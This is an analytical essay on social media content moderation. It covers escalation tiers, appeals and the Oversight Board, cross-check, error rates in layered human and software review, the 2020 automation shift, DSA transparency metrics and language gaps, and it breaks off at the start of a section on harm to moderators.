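A moderator who can't decide about a post, or isn't allowed to, can escalate it to someone more senior. A user who disagrees with the decision can appeal. In both cases, a second decision is most likely to improve on the first if the new reviewer has more time, information or authority.

### Facebook's three tiers

The best-known description of escalation is in Kate Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018), a law review article. Klonick interviewed moderators and policy staff and studied the manuals that leaked from oDesk in 2012. She describes three tiers at Facebook:

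| Tier | Who they were | What reached them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Moderators, typically in call centres in countries such as India, the Philippines and Turkey | Lower-priority reports, such as nudity and insults |
| 2 | Supervisors and experienced specialists | Suicide, self-harm, terrorism and imminent violence, plus posts that Tier 3 escalated or disagreed about |
| 1 | Lawyers and policy staff, mostly at headquarters | Doubtful cases that supervisors sent up |

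A Tier 3 moderator could remove a post, leave it up or escalate it. Users chose a reason when they reported a post, and the form sent the most urgent reports straight to Tier 2. Facebook also often gave the same post to several Tier 3 moderators and escalated it if they disagreed, which can identify a hard case even when no single moderator found it hard.

Much of this account comes from one anonymous Tier 2 supervisor who worked at Facebook until 2012. The supervisor remembered few levels between the front line and headquarters and sent doubtful cases "up the chain". Facebook had only recently begun to outsource moderation at the time, so the chain is probably longer now.

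### What moderators had to escalate

One of the leaked manuals listed subjects that moderators had to escalate even if they were sure of the answer, including child nudity, self-harm, credible threats, the poaching of endangered animals and Holocaust denial. The list also included maps of Kurdistan, burning Turkish flags and any attack on Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Some of these posts could mean that a person was in danger, while others could get the company into trouble with a government.

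The manual defined a credible threat by features that a moderator could see. A threat qualified if it was possible to carry out and contained three of four details: a time, a place, a method and a specific target. Other threats also qualified, including those that targeted a head of state or offered a bounty. A threat to stab a named woman at a fraternity party had a method, a target and a place, so the moderator had to escalate it. A threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve didn't qualify because nobody could carry it out.

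Under this test, the words "I'm going to kill you" would have stayed with the first moderator because they specify only a target. That applies both to the joke at the swimming pool and to the same words from a violent former husband who knew where his target lived.

Exceptions to a strict rule also had to come from more senior staff. One version of the manual told moderators to remove graphic images, with no exception for news. If the news agency's photograph of the killing was gory enough to fall under that rule, a Tier 3 moderator had no authority to keep it up for its news value. Klonick describes a similar case at YouTube, which removed a video of an Egyptian dissident being beaten and restored it once staff understood its political significance.

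### Press attention and personal contacts

In September 2016, Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from a napalm attack. It also suspended Tom Egeland, the Norwegian author who had posted it. The editor of the newspaper Aftenposten and Norway's prime minister posted the picture too, and Facebook removed it again. The editor then printed an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on the paper's front page. Within hours, Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, called the removal a mistake and promised new rules.

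Dave Willner, Facebook's former head of content policy, told Klonick that the company had probably removed the picture thousands of times before. Klonick knew of no earlier case in which Facebook had put it back. The moderators may have applied the nudity rule correctly each time, in which case better accuracy wouldn't have kept the picture up. Somebody had to change the rule, and the people who could change it paid attention when a newspaper and a prime minister complained.

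Personal contacts can also speed up escalation. In 2012 the writer Soraya Chemaly emailed Sandberg about Facebook pages that depicted violence against women, and Sandberg quickly put her in touch with the head of global policy. A member of a group that campaigns against hate speech told Klonick that Facebook tended to look at its reports sooner. Outside groups may well recognise a dangerous post before a distant moderator does, but this arrangement favours people with contacts at the company.

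The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes a case in which knowing Meta employees helped a journalist get her complaints escalated. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of her with a bullseye over her face, and Meta did not promptly review either one. She complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated her complaints twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed a post that called her a whore. It identified the threats and permanently disabled the account only after the second.

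The Board concluded that someone without her connections would have had no recourse. It also suggested that Meta may have missed the threats because it lacked specific guidance on when an account is dangerous enough to disable immediately. The Board wanted more detailed criteria but warned that too much detail could lead reviewers to apply them mechanically. The old three-detail test illustrates the risk, since an image of a face behind a bullseye identifies a target and perhaps a method, but no time or place.

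### FanBase, where moderators helped to write the rules

Moderators at a smaller company had much more influence over hard cases. In *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon report interviews from autumn 2020 with 19 members of the in-house trust and safety team at a company they call FanBase. It ran millions of chat rooms, had about 10 million monthly active users and employed about 40 people in trust and safety. Users also moderated their own rooms.

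A new analyst with a difficult report could ask her colleagues in the team chat or go to a manager's office hours. She was expected to get a second person's agreement before deleting a very large room. After six months, analysts chose a speciality. Experienced staff could form "squads" for subjects such as extremism, child sexual abuse and self-harm, which kept much of the expertise inside the team.

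The team also discussed questions that Facebook would have left to its policy staff. Around the 2020 US presidential election, false claims that the vote was being stolen began to spread in right-wing chat rooms. The moderators debated for an hour or two whether to act against the users who spread the claims or the rooms that allowed them. One analyst worried that the mostly left-leaning team was being too lenient to avoid looking biased. He didn't think they had reached a real conclusion, but believed they had ended up warning some users. According to Roberts and colleagues, this debate became a first attempt at a company-wide policy on misinformation.

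A few years before the interviews, far-right extremists used FanBase to plan a violent white supremacist event, which shaped the team's attitude to risk. The press reported the connection widely, and the company responded by creating the anti-extremism squad. One specialist said it was better to act a little too often than to act too little and have someone die, with FanBase in the newspaper. Moderators who think this way will accept more wrongful removals to prevent a rare disaster. Only four of the 19 had worked there for more than two years, so most knew about the event second-hand.

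Informal decisions became harder as the company grew. When the team had 13 or 14 members, most of them could sit in a circle and settle a question in 10 or 20 minutes without writing anything down. By late 2020, the team had hired 16 analysts during the pandemic, and the company had formed a separate policy team.

### What vendor moderators can send up

FanBase expected its established moderators to handle 500 reports a week. In a 40-hour week, that allows nearly five minutes per report, about 15 times the 19 seconds per item that moderators in India had. A FanBase moderator could therefore ask a colleague about a post and still meet her target.

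Vendor contracts also limit what a moderator can raise. At Indian vendors whose moderators only tagged posts, a senior colleague could review each post again, but nobody at the vendor controlled the policy. FanBase moderators, by contrast, could raise questions about the policy as well as about individual posts.

This difference matters most when the rule itself is faulty. The Swedish post about violence against women failed seven reviews under the same faulty guidance, and an eighth would probably have had the same result.

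FanBase is not a fair test of in-house moderation in general, though, because it paid its trust and safety staff an average of $90,000 a year, according to its head of policy, and was far smaller than Facebook or TikTok. A large platform could employ its moderators directly and still give them only 20 seconds per post.

### The managers who receive hard cases

Front-line moderators rarely see what happens to a case after it leaves them. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety professionals between June 2023 and July 2024. Most were or had been managers or directors, and nearly three-quarters had at least ten years' experience. The study is about the emotional side of the work rather than escalation, but it includes many descriptions of how senior staff make difficult decisions.

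An investigator who might receive six cases a day had to judge which was the most dangerous and whether she had time to look further, while also treating the accused users fairly. Another participant said there was a "right way to be wrong", which was to make the kind of mistake you will regret least when mistakes are certain. He would rather inconvenience one person than let another come to physical harm. A front-line moderator has less reason to think this way if her accuracy score counts both kinds of mistake equally.

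Sometimes senior staff have to consider more than the rule itself. One participant gave the example of Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving. Keeping a post up wouldn't end the ban and might get a woman killed, so if she asked the company to remove it, staff had to find a way to protect her.

An escalation can also produce a new tool. Around 2014, Islamic State was publishing videos of its executions, and users uploaded new copies as fast as staff removed the old ones. One participant's team asked the company's engineers for software that would find every matching image and video, because even a thousand people couldn't have caught them all.

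Staff far from headquarters have more trouble getting decisions from senior leaders. A participant who had worked in India said there were few such leaders there or elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. Even if staff worked late, they overlapped with colleagues in the United States for only three or four hours. An urgent case from the region may therefore have to wait, or someone with less authority may have to decide it.

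Researchers disagree about whom these managers mainly protect. Most of the managers Shulruff and Menking interviewed said they wanted to keep users safe. An earlier study by Denyer Willis, based on 64 interviews and observation of a group of staff from several companies, concluded that managers mainly protect their employers. Denyer Willis's observations are worth taking seriously because people tend to describe their own motives kindly in interviews. But the two aims often lead to the same decision, as with the FanBase specialist, who feared both a death and the headline about it.

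### Government and company priorities in China

Moderators at Chinese platforms consider the state's demands as part of routine review. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Human–algorithm interactions in platform governance*, observed work inside three very large Chinese platforms and interviewed staff, with the companies' cooperation. Moderators there have to balance the risk that the government may punish the company for leaving up a post that officials consider a threat to political security against the traffic and money the company loses if they block too much.

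The platforms train their software to be overly strict, which satisfies the government, and moderators then review its decisions more flexibly. For example, the software might flag a popular video about a flood because the speaker mentions local officials, and a moderator might release it if she thinks the authorities would tolerate it. The platforms then use these corrections to adjust the software and the written guidelines.

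In *Unpacking platform governance through meaningful human agency*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) argue that the software helps moderators with different views develop a shared understanding of what the state and the company want. Chatterjee and colleagues' study suggests a less favourable view of automation. Moderators' freedom still has firm limits, and Zhao and Zhang call it "bounded discretion".

The companies' cooperation gave the researchers rare access but may have affected what they saw. Their conclusion that this process makes decisions more accurate depends on what counts as accurate. For example, a moderator who blocks a true report that a user had good reason to publish can still satisfy both the government and her employer.

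### Meta's separate review of prominent accounts

At Meta, well-known users could get a second review without asking for it. Under a programme called cross-check, the company kept lists of accounts belonging to politicians, celebrities, news organisations, business partners and others. When a post appeared to break a rule, Meta would usually remove it at once, but if the user was on a list, the post stayed up until additional people had reviewed it. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked documents, that the programme had covered 5.8 million users in 2020.

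Such posts are worth checking twice because a wrongful removal from a news organisation's account affects many readers, and Meta makes enough mistakes that some will involve important posts. Senior staff also sometimes want to make an exception to the rules. In October 2016, after employees asked why some of Donald Trump's posts remained up despite breaking the hate speech rules, Facebook's policy team said it would allow more posts that people found newsworthy. According to Klonick, many employees still thought the company was applying its rules unfairly.

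The Oversight Board criticised Meta's cross-check programme in an opinion published in December 2022. Meta had said the programme served its human rights commitments, but the Board found that it seemed designed more directly to serve business interests. Reviews took more than five days on average, during which posts that broke the rules could keep spreading. Meta also hadn't measured whether the extra reviews made its decisions more accurate. The Board asked Meta to separate business partners from users whose posts matter for human rights, such as journalists, and to hide seriously harmful posts while they waited for review.

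By then Meta had added a second route, in which software could select any user's post for extra review. This makes the system fairer only if Meta employs enough reviewers. Cross-check also protects what prominent people post, not the people themselves. It would not have helped the journalist with the bullseye over her face, because somebody else had posted the threats.

### Who decides an appeal

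An appeal can reach a decision that nobody at the company doubted. When Klonick was writing in 2018, the right to one depended heavily on the platform:

- Facebook accepted appeals over removed profiles and pages, but not over individual posts.
- YouTube accepted appeals over removed videos, but a user who lost an appeal against a "strike", a recorded penalty, couldn't contest another for 60 days.
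- Twitter accepted appeals against any action under its rules and, where possible, used staff with the relevant cultural knowledge.

In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act sets a minimum standard for appeals on all but the smallest platforms. Users must have at least six months after a decision to complain, free of charge. They can contest removals, demotions and account suspensions, and people who reported a post can contest a decision to leave it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which can't be fully automated. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute settlement body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform.

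This ban on purely automated decisions covers the complaint and not the original removal, so software can still take down a post by itself. The law also sets no minimum time for a person to review a complaint. A moderator who confirms the software's recommendation after three seconds has taken part in the decision, but this does little for the user. Outsiders can't easily tell such a review from a careful one.

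Users of Meta's platforms may also be able to turn to the Oversight Board. Arab News' *Meta ‘supreme court’ calls for clear rules on account bans* (2026) describes the Board's members as prominent figures from academia, media and civil society. Klonick studied the Board's creation from inside Facebook. She described its purpose as reviewing appeals over users' posts and recommending policy, and observed that it could be a "convenient scapegoat" for controversial decisions. The book chapter *Actually existing platform self-constraint up to a point* replies that this might be a good thing, because people who trust the Board to be fair may be less likely to suspect the company's staff of political censorship and more willing to follow its rules.

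### Appeals against disabled accounts

The Board's charter doesn't let it hear appeals from banned users, although Arab News calls it their last resort. The case about the threatened journalist was the Board's first on a permanently disabled account, and the Board could take it only because Meta referred it. The Board agreed with the ban after examining five posts that Meta had chosen. It had a statement from the journalist but none from the banned user.

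Meta can give users strikes for less serious violations. Strikes expire after a year, but enough of them lead to an account ban. A sufficiently serious violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, can lead to an immediate ban. The Oversight Board found Meta's published rules confusing. One page listed five strikes as the threshold for a possible 30-day block on creating content, and another listed ten.

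Instagram also had no penalty between a ban and a temporary block on live streaming, which is available only to users with more than 1,000 followers. Meta had temporarily blocked the banned user from live streaming ten times, although none of the five posts was a live broadcast. The Board thought a temporary block on posting would be more likely to change people's behaviour.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission. Many came from people who said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation though they had never posted any such material. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. People with a grievance had the most reason to write, so the comments can't show how common wrongful bans are. A Board member writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision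 But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that small business owners can lose their livelihoods through a ban, and other users their whole photo libraries.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. Instead, it published five principles for the industry:

- Companies should explain clearly which violations lead to a ban, and after how many strikes.
- Banned users should get detailed reasons, including whether a government asked for the review and what part automation played.
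- Companies should share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
- Users should be able to explain their appeals in writing, and borderline cases should have priority for human review.
- Companies should publish detailed figures on disabled accounts, including how many they referred to the police, a decision that chatbot companies now face too.

The Board also objected to appeals in which a company reruns the same automated process on a case and expects a different result. Suppose 1,000 people appeal their bans, 100 of which were wrong. The same software, with the same settings and information, will probably confirm all 1,000. A moderator who takes a quick fresh look and is right 80% of the time will restore 80 of the wrongly banned accounts, but also 180 that deserved their bans. If she is right 95% of the time, those numbers become 95 and 45. To be that accurate,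 she may need information the first reviewer lacked, such as the user's explanation that a stranger had taken over the account.

The Board's principle on human review is weaker than the EU rule, which requires staff to supervise decisions on every complaint. The principle also depends on recognising which cases are borderline. If software selects those cases using its own confidence scores, it will leave out mistaken bans with high confidence scores, including those based on false accusations of child exploitation. The Board did say that human review was especially important when a single violation leads to a ban.

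## What the combined system gets wrong

Careful review of appeals corrects some mistakes after users complain, but preventing mistakes requires knowing where they began. A classifier may have scored a post wrongly, or a moderator may have misread it. Sometimes both followed a faulty rule, or the post went to the wrong team or to nobody. Better training for moderators would prevent only the mistakes that moderators make.

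### Where mistakes begin

Faulty software can affect many people at once. Meta says a bug caused wrongful removals to more than double for a very short time in the last quarter of 2025, though it doesn't say which rule or system was involved. Engineers can fix a bug outright, but they have a harder time when a classifier works as designed and still can't tell, for example, a dangerous dare from a harmless one.

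A moderator's mistake usually affects a single post, as with the posts about abortion that six of seven moderators misjudged, but a faulty rule can lead careful moderators to make the same mistake, as in the seven reviews of the Swedish post about violence against women.

Routing mistakes are harder to notice because they can happen without anyone making a decision. Meta's slow response to the pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face was a routing failure.

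The route a post takes through moderation can also determine whether anyone can correct a mistake. In January 2022, an Instagram account posted a clip of a drill rap track. London's Metropolitan Police, fearing gang retaliation, asked Meta to review every post containing the track, and Meta removed the clip under its rule on violence and incitement. The Oversight Board later overturned that decision, as Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board* (2025) recounts. The Board also recommended that users be able to appeal to it against decisions made through Meta's internal escalation, which they previously could not do.

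### One cartoon in a matching bank

A single case can involve several of these failures. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed it 16 months later, when it had been viewed three times and nobody had reported it.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the cartoon's removal to a moderator who had mistakenly added it to a matching bank, a list of image fingerprints, for material about criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before a picture was added to the bank. Once the cartoon was in the bank, software removed identical copies across the platform. Meta told the Board how many copies were removed but barred it from publishing the figure.

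Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won. Each successful appeal restored one copy but left the fingerprint in the bank, so the software could keep removing other copies. The high rate of successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had removed the picture from the bank.

The user in the Board's case was among those whose appeals failed. Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason from its rule on dangerous organisations to its rule on violence and incitement. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. A second reviewer can thus see that the original reason makes no sense and still find another reason to keep the post down.

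The Board asked Meta to re-examine banked pictures when appeals against their removal often succeed, and to publish how often permitted material ends up in the banks. At the time, Meta couldn't say how accurate its banks were for each rule. Meta later reported in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a "hygiene sweep", a tool that uses appeals to find patterns in wrongful removals.

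### Why accurate moderators make so many wrongful removals

In the earlier worked example, software sent moderators 21,201 posts, of which 1,500 broke a rule and 19,701 did not. If moderators judge 95% of each group correctly, they remove 1,425 of the rule-breaking posts and miss 75. They also remove 5% of the permitted posts, or about 985. In total they remove 2,410 posts, and 41% of those are mistakes.

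These moderators would meet the 95% target that moderators in India and Barcelona described if the auditor were always right. Their removals are so often wrong because the queue contains 13 permitted posts for every rule-breaking one, so wrongly removing a small share of the permitted posts can produce nearly as many removals as correctly removing most of the rule-breaking ones. If half the queue broke a rule, the same moderators would be wrong in only 5% of their removals. To get that figure down to 10% in the original queue, they would have to judge 99.2% of posts correctly.

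The next table adds the posts that the software removed before the queue formed.

| Who removed the posts | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Share of removals that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3,000 | 199 | 6% |
| Moderators | 1,425 | 985 | 41% |
| Both together | 4,425 | 1,184 | 21% |

The software removed only the posts it classified with the most confidence and left the doubtful ones to the moderators. Its results look much better than theirs, but they are therefore weak evidence of which would do better on the same posts.

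Real moderators probably do better than this on permitted posts, since many are obviously harmless. But some queues are full of permitted material. YouTube says in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that each quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that software had flagged.

### Posts that review can't recover

The example system misses 575 of the 5,000 rule-breaking posts. Moderators overlook 75 of them. The other 500 score below the lower threshold and never reach the queue, so more moderators, or even perfect ones, wouldn't catch them unless the platform also lowered the threshold or found those posts some other way.

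Moderators in this system check only what the software flags. A rule-breaking post comes down only if the software flags it and, if it goes to review, a moderator also recognises it, so each layer adds misses of its own. The software misses 10% of rule-breaking posts and moderators miss 5%. Multiplying these rates to estimate that 0.5% of rule-breaking posts, or 25 posts, get past both would be correct if moderators checked everything the software let through and their mistakes were unrelated to the software's.

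### When two layers make the same mistake

Rechecking helps only as far as the second reviewer can see what the first one got wrong. For any two layers,

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first was wrong)

The last term is the second layer's ordinary error rate if the two layers' mistakes are independent, but it can be close to 1 if both layers fail on the same kind of content.

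Suppose a second moderator, also 95% accurate, checks all 2,410 removals. If her mistakes are independent, she will reverse all but about 49 of the 985 wrongful removals. She will also restore about 71 posts that should have stayed down. At ten seconds a post, the check takes less than seven hours, which seems like little work for the improvement.

Now suppose that four in five of the wrongful removals came from a shortcut, such as removing every post with a highlighted slur, and that the second moderator learned the same shortcut. She will confirm all 788 of those removals and about 10 of the rest, so 798 permitted posts will still be down after two reviews.

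Moderators would also catch fewer of the software's misses if they tended to make the same mistakes. If they did read the 500 posts that the software never flagged, they would overlook only about 25, assuming their mistakes were independent of the software's. But if 300 of the posts contained a coded insult that none of the moderators knew, they would overlook about 310.

Layers of moderation can easily make the same mistakes, because moderators share guidelines and tools, and classifiers learn from moderators' labels. The cartoon got into the bank even though two reviewers had to agree. A second reviewer adds more protection when they have different information, for example because they speak the user's dialect or can read the whole conversation.

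### When platforms sent moderators home

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, YouTube and Facebook sent many moderators home and relied more on software. This is the closest thing to a public experiment on what moderators contribute, although people were also using social media differently and both companies were changing their software.

With fewer reviewers available, YouTube let software remove more videos by itself, knowingly accepting lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removing only as much as the remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more forbidden videos up. Removals in those two areas more than tripled. They included dares, challenges and other innocently posted videos that software flagged as possibly endangering children.

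YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter (Axios, *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 2020). Appeals rose about as much, from 166,000 to 325,000 (Tubefilter, 2020), so users were not much more likely to appeal a removal than before. But YouTube reversed 50% of appealed removals, up from 25%, so the number of reinstated videos roughly quadrupled.

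The doubled success rate of appeals is good evidence that removals had become less accurate, and YouTube said so. It is much weaker evidence of how many removals were wrong, because users appealed fewer than 3% of them. YouTube reinstated about 160,000 videos, or 1.4% of all removals. If half of all removals were wrong, as was the case for appealed ones, the total would be 5.7 million. The true number was probably somewhere between the two. YouTube limited the damage by mostly not giving users strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, and it assigned extra staff to appeals.

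At Facebook, the result depended on the rule. The table shows how many posts Facebook and Instagram acted on. The figures come from press coverage and two reports by Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president for integrity.

| Posts acted on | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Facebook: suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 | – |
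| Instagram: hate speech | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | – | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: child nudity and exploitation | – | 481,000 | 1.0 million |

Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explained that Facebook relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and child exploitation. The reviewers' decisions also helped the software find copies of those posts, so fewer reviewers meant fewer automated removals too. Hate speech removals more than doubled after Facebook extended its automation to more languages.

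The shortage of moderators can't explain the whole fall in suicide and self-injury removals. They had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020), but Facebook didn't send its reviewers home until March.

Facebook also lost some of its ways of noticing mistakes. It couldn't always offer appeals, so the number of appeals fell sharply, which someone looking only at that number might have mistaken for better moderation. It couldn't calculate the prevalence of violent content or adult nudity either.

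Both companies then brought people back. MyJoyOnline reported that YouTube had told the Financial Times in September 2020 that it was bringing moderators back because software had not matched their accuracy. Facebook's reviewers mostly resumed work from home. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) shows that the number of posts about suicide and self-injury that Instagram acted on had more than quadrupled by the third quarter. Hate speech removals on Facebook stayed near their new level, so the company evidently kept the automation it had added there.

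Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) concludes that enforcement isn't a choice between reviewers and AI. This fits the evidence from 2020, but platforms now use much stronger software.

### What the reported accuracy figures measure

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report accuracy but didn't define it, so companies at first chose their own definitions. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine*, TikTok counted a removal as accurate unless it reinstated the video or advertisement after an appeal. A wrongful removal that nobody appealed therefore counted as accurate. X reported how often it overturned suspensions, including those that people had decided.

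Common templates now apply to platforms' transparency reports, and platforms published the first of these reports in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The reports give accuracy, precision and recall, but the figures Trujillo and colleagues collected from them still appear to come from very different tests.

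This can be checked with some algebra. If A is accuracy, P is precision and R is recall, and all three come from the same set of posts, the share of those posts that break a rule must be

(1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

The denominator is the number of mistakes (wrongful removals plus misses) per rule-breaking post. Dividing the overall error rate by it gives the share of posts in the test that broke the rules. The last column of the table shows this share, calculated from the published figures.

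| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested posts that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | roughly 75% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | none possible |

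Facebook and YouTube seem to have tested their software on roughly ordinary posts, where violations are rare. TikTok's figures only fit a test set in which nearly every post breaks a rule, such as posts that its software had already flagged. We can therefore infer little from its recall of 0.938 about the violations that the software never flagged. Facebook's recall of 0.52 may be much lower simply because its test was harder and more representative.

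Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy can't all come from a single set of posts, because that precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 0.88. Snapchat reported its figures by country, so the published totals may be averages, which don't describe any one test and don't have to be consistent with each other. Averaging could also distort the other results in the last column.

### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

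Meta publishes a separate global precision figure that includes removals by both people and software. Meta estimates it by having reviewers relabel a sample of removed posts, according to its *Precision* (2025). Two people may check the same post, and a third decides if they disagree. The measurement covers most removals but not yet all of them.

By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about one removal in 11 or 12 was a mistake. That error rate is lower than Meta's January 2025 estimate of one or two mistakes in every ten enforcement actions, but the earlier estimate left out large spam attacks, so the two may not be directly comparable.

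Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. A company can reduce wrongful removals just by removing less, without becoming more accurate. Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). If precision had stayed the same, wrongful removals under that rule would have fallen by 54%.

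The reduction was even larger on Instagram in the EU, where Meta cut the amount of moderation by 74% during 2025. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, published by the Danish ministry Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet, attributes this figure to the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar. The figure can't be compared directly with Meta's claim, which covers a different region, but a count of mistakes is hard to interpret without the number of removals.

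### Reversal rates

For years, the only judgments platforms have published on individual removals have been the results of appeals. Tubefilter reported that YouTube reinstated 22% of appealed videos in late 2019, close to the rates at Facebook (24.2%) and Reddit (19.2%). More recently, platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of contested decisions.

YouTube's creator liaison, Matt Koval, pointed out that a very high reversal rate would suggest that the company made many mistakes, while a very low one would suggest that it never corrected them. A platform can also lower its rate by reviewing appeals carelessly. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, YouTube gives appeals to a senior reviewer who didn't make the original decision. Its reversals should therefore be more informative than those of a platform that reruns the same software.

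In YouTube's 2019 figures, users appealed only 1.9% of 5.9 million removals. Someone who earns a living from a channel has more reason to appeal than someone who posted one joke.

Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* shows what an outsider can and can't infer from such data. In late 2024, Meta acted on 66.6 million posts for adult nudity and sexual activity, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. Users might have posted more of it, the software might have caught more, or the company might have started removing permitted posts. The number of appeals stayed level, but more than twice as many succeeded. Davy infers that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat, but he couldn't work out by how much because nobody knows how many affected users didn't appeal.

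### Languages and dialects

Software can have high overall recall and still hardly work in one language. Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 rule-breaking posts in the worked example are in a less widely spoken language, and the software flags only 40 of them. If it flags 91% of the others, its overall recall is still 90%. Making it work equally well in that language would raise overall recall by about one percentage point, so a company that watches only the overall figure has little reason to fix the problem.

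To expose such gaps, EU law requires the largest platforms to report accuracy for each of the 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 in the first harmonised reports. X covered seven, and Pinterest provided no breakdown. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, which in Belgium would combine Dutch, French and German.

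Even complete reports would leave out Arabic, Turkish and other languages that millions of people in the EU speak. They also don't separate dialects within each official language, so a classifier could do well on standard German and badly on a regional dialect with little effect on the published figure.

Facebook's results from 2020 give some idea of how much software can miss before a company adapts it to a language. Rosen attributed the jump in hate speech removals that spring to new or improved automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian, Burmese and English. Much of what the software now removed had probably been staying up. Some of the increase may have been wrongful removals, but Facebook published no figures separating those from correct removals.

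Stenzel and colleagues argue that platforms invest very little in moderating minority languages, and that they wrongly delete a disproportionate share of marginalised people's posts while leaving up hatred against them. One of their examples is Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian professor murdered in 2021. Hate speech and false claims about him had circulated on Facebook, which didn't remove them despite several reports. The case became part of a lawsuit against Meta. Reports should bring posts the classifier missed to a moderator, so the classifier can't be the only thing that failed, but the published account doesn't show whether language was the cause.

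The same researchers cite a 2024 paper by Lee, Gligorić and colleagues, which found that people who describe encounters with racism are "silenced online by humans and machines". The mother who quotes the slur a man shouted at her son is one example. If moderators and software both tend to remove posts like hers, passing the posts from one to the other won't protect her. Lee and colleagues reported promising results from rewording the guidelines, which suggests that the way platforms explain their rules is part of the problem.

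### Why no public figure measures true accuracy

Davy distinguishes counts of what a system did, such as removals and appeals, from measurements that require someone to judge whether it was right. Software can produce the counts by itself. To measure accuracy, people have to review random samples of both the posts the platform removed and the posts it left up. Outsiders can't draw either sample, because removed posts are no longer visible and many of the others are private.

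Platforms can draw both samples, and they have long used such measurements internally. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. They also warned against using appeal reversals as the only public measure of accuracy. Davy criticises Meta for never publishing precision and recall, though it has published global precision since December 2025, without a matching figure for recall.

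Internal measurements also depend on fallible labels, and labeling errors distort them most when violations are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of views are of forbidden posts and labelers wrongly mark one in 1,000 harmless views as a violation. The measured prevalence will be about 0.2%, twice the true figure. Meta's measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose after the company retrained its reviewers.

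Changes to the rules also affect the figures. Google reported that YouTube's measured rate of views of forbidden videos rose slightly in early 2025, after it tightened its policy on online gambling and videos it had previously allowed became violations. All of these figures measure whether a decision followed the platform's rules at the time, so a removal under a bad rule counts as correct.

Outside groups can run small tests by reporting posts and checking whether platforms remove them. The German organisation HateAid did this with illegal content, and its *Rights without reach* (2025) found the lowest removal rates at YouTube, a decline at Meta's platforms, a slight improvement from a low level at TikTok, and high rates at X. Such a test identifies missed violations that the platforms' own statistics may leave out. But it covers only posts that the group had already found and reported,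 and it can't show how many permitted posts a platform removed along with the illegal ones.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act could eventually help, because it lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. Davy expects it will take some time to learn what those requests can reveal.

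## How the work harms moderators and what reduces the harm

Moderators can suffer from what they watch, how fast they have to watch it, and how little they are allowed to say about it afterwards. Surveys show that many are distressed, but researchers know much less about which part of the job causes the distress or what relieves it.

### Four kinds of harm

Studies and lawsuits use several overlapping terms for the harm:

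- Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a diagnosis for people who, after a traumatic event, have persistent unwanted memories of it, avoid reminders, stay on alert and feel lasting fear, anger or other negative emotions.
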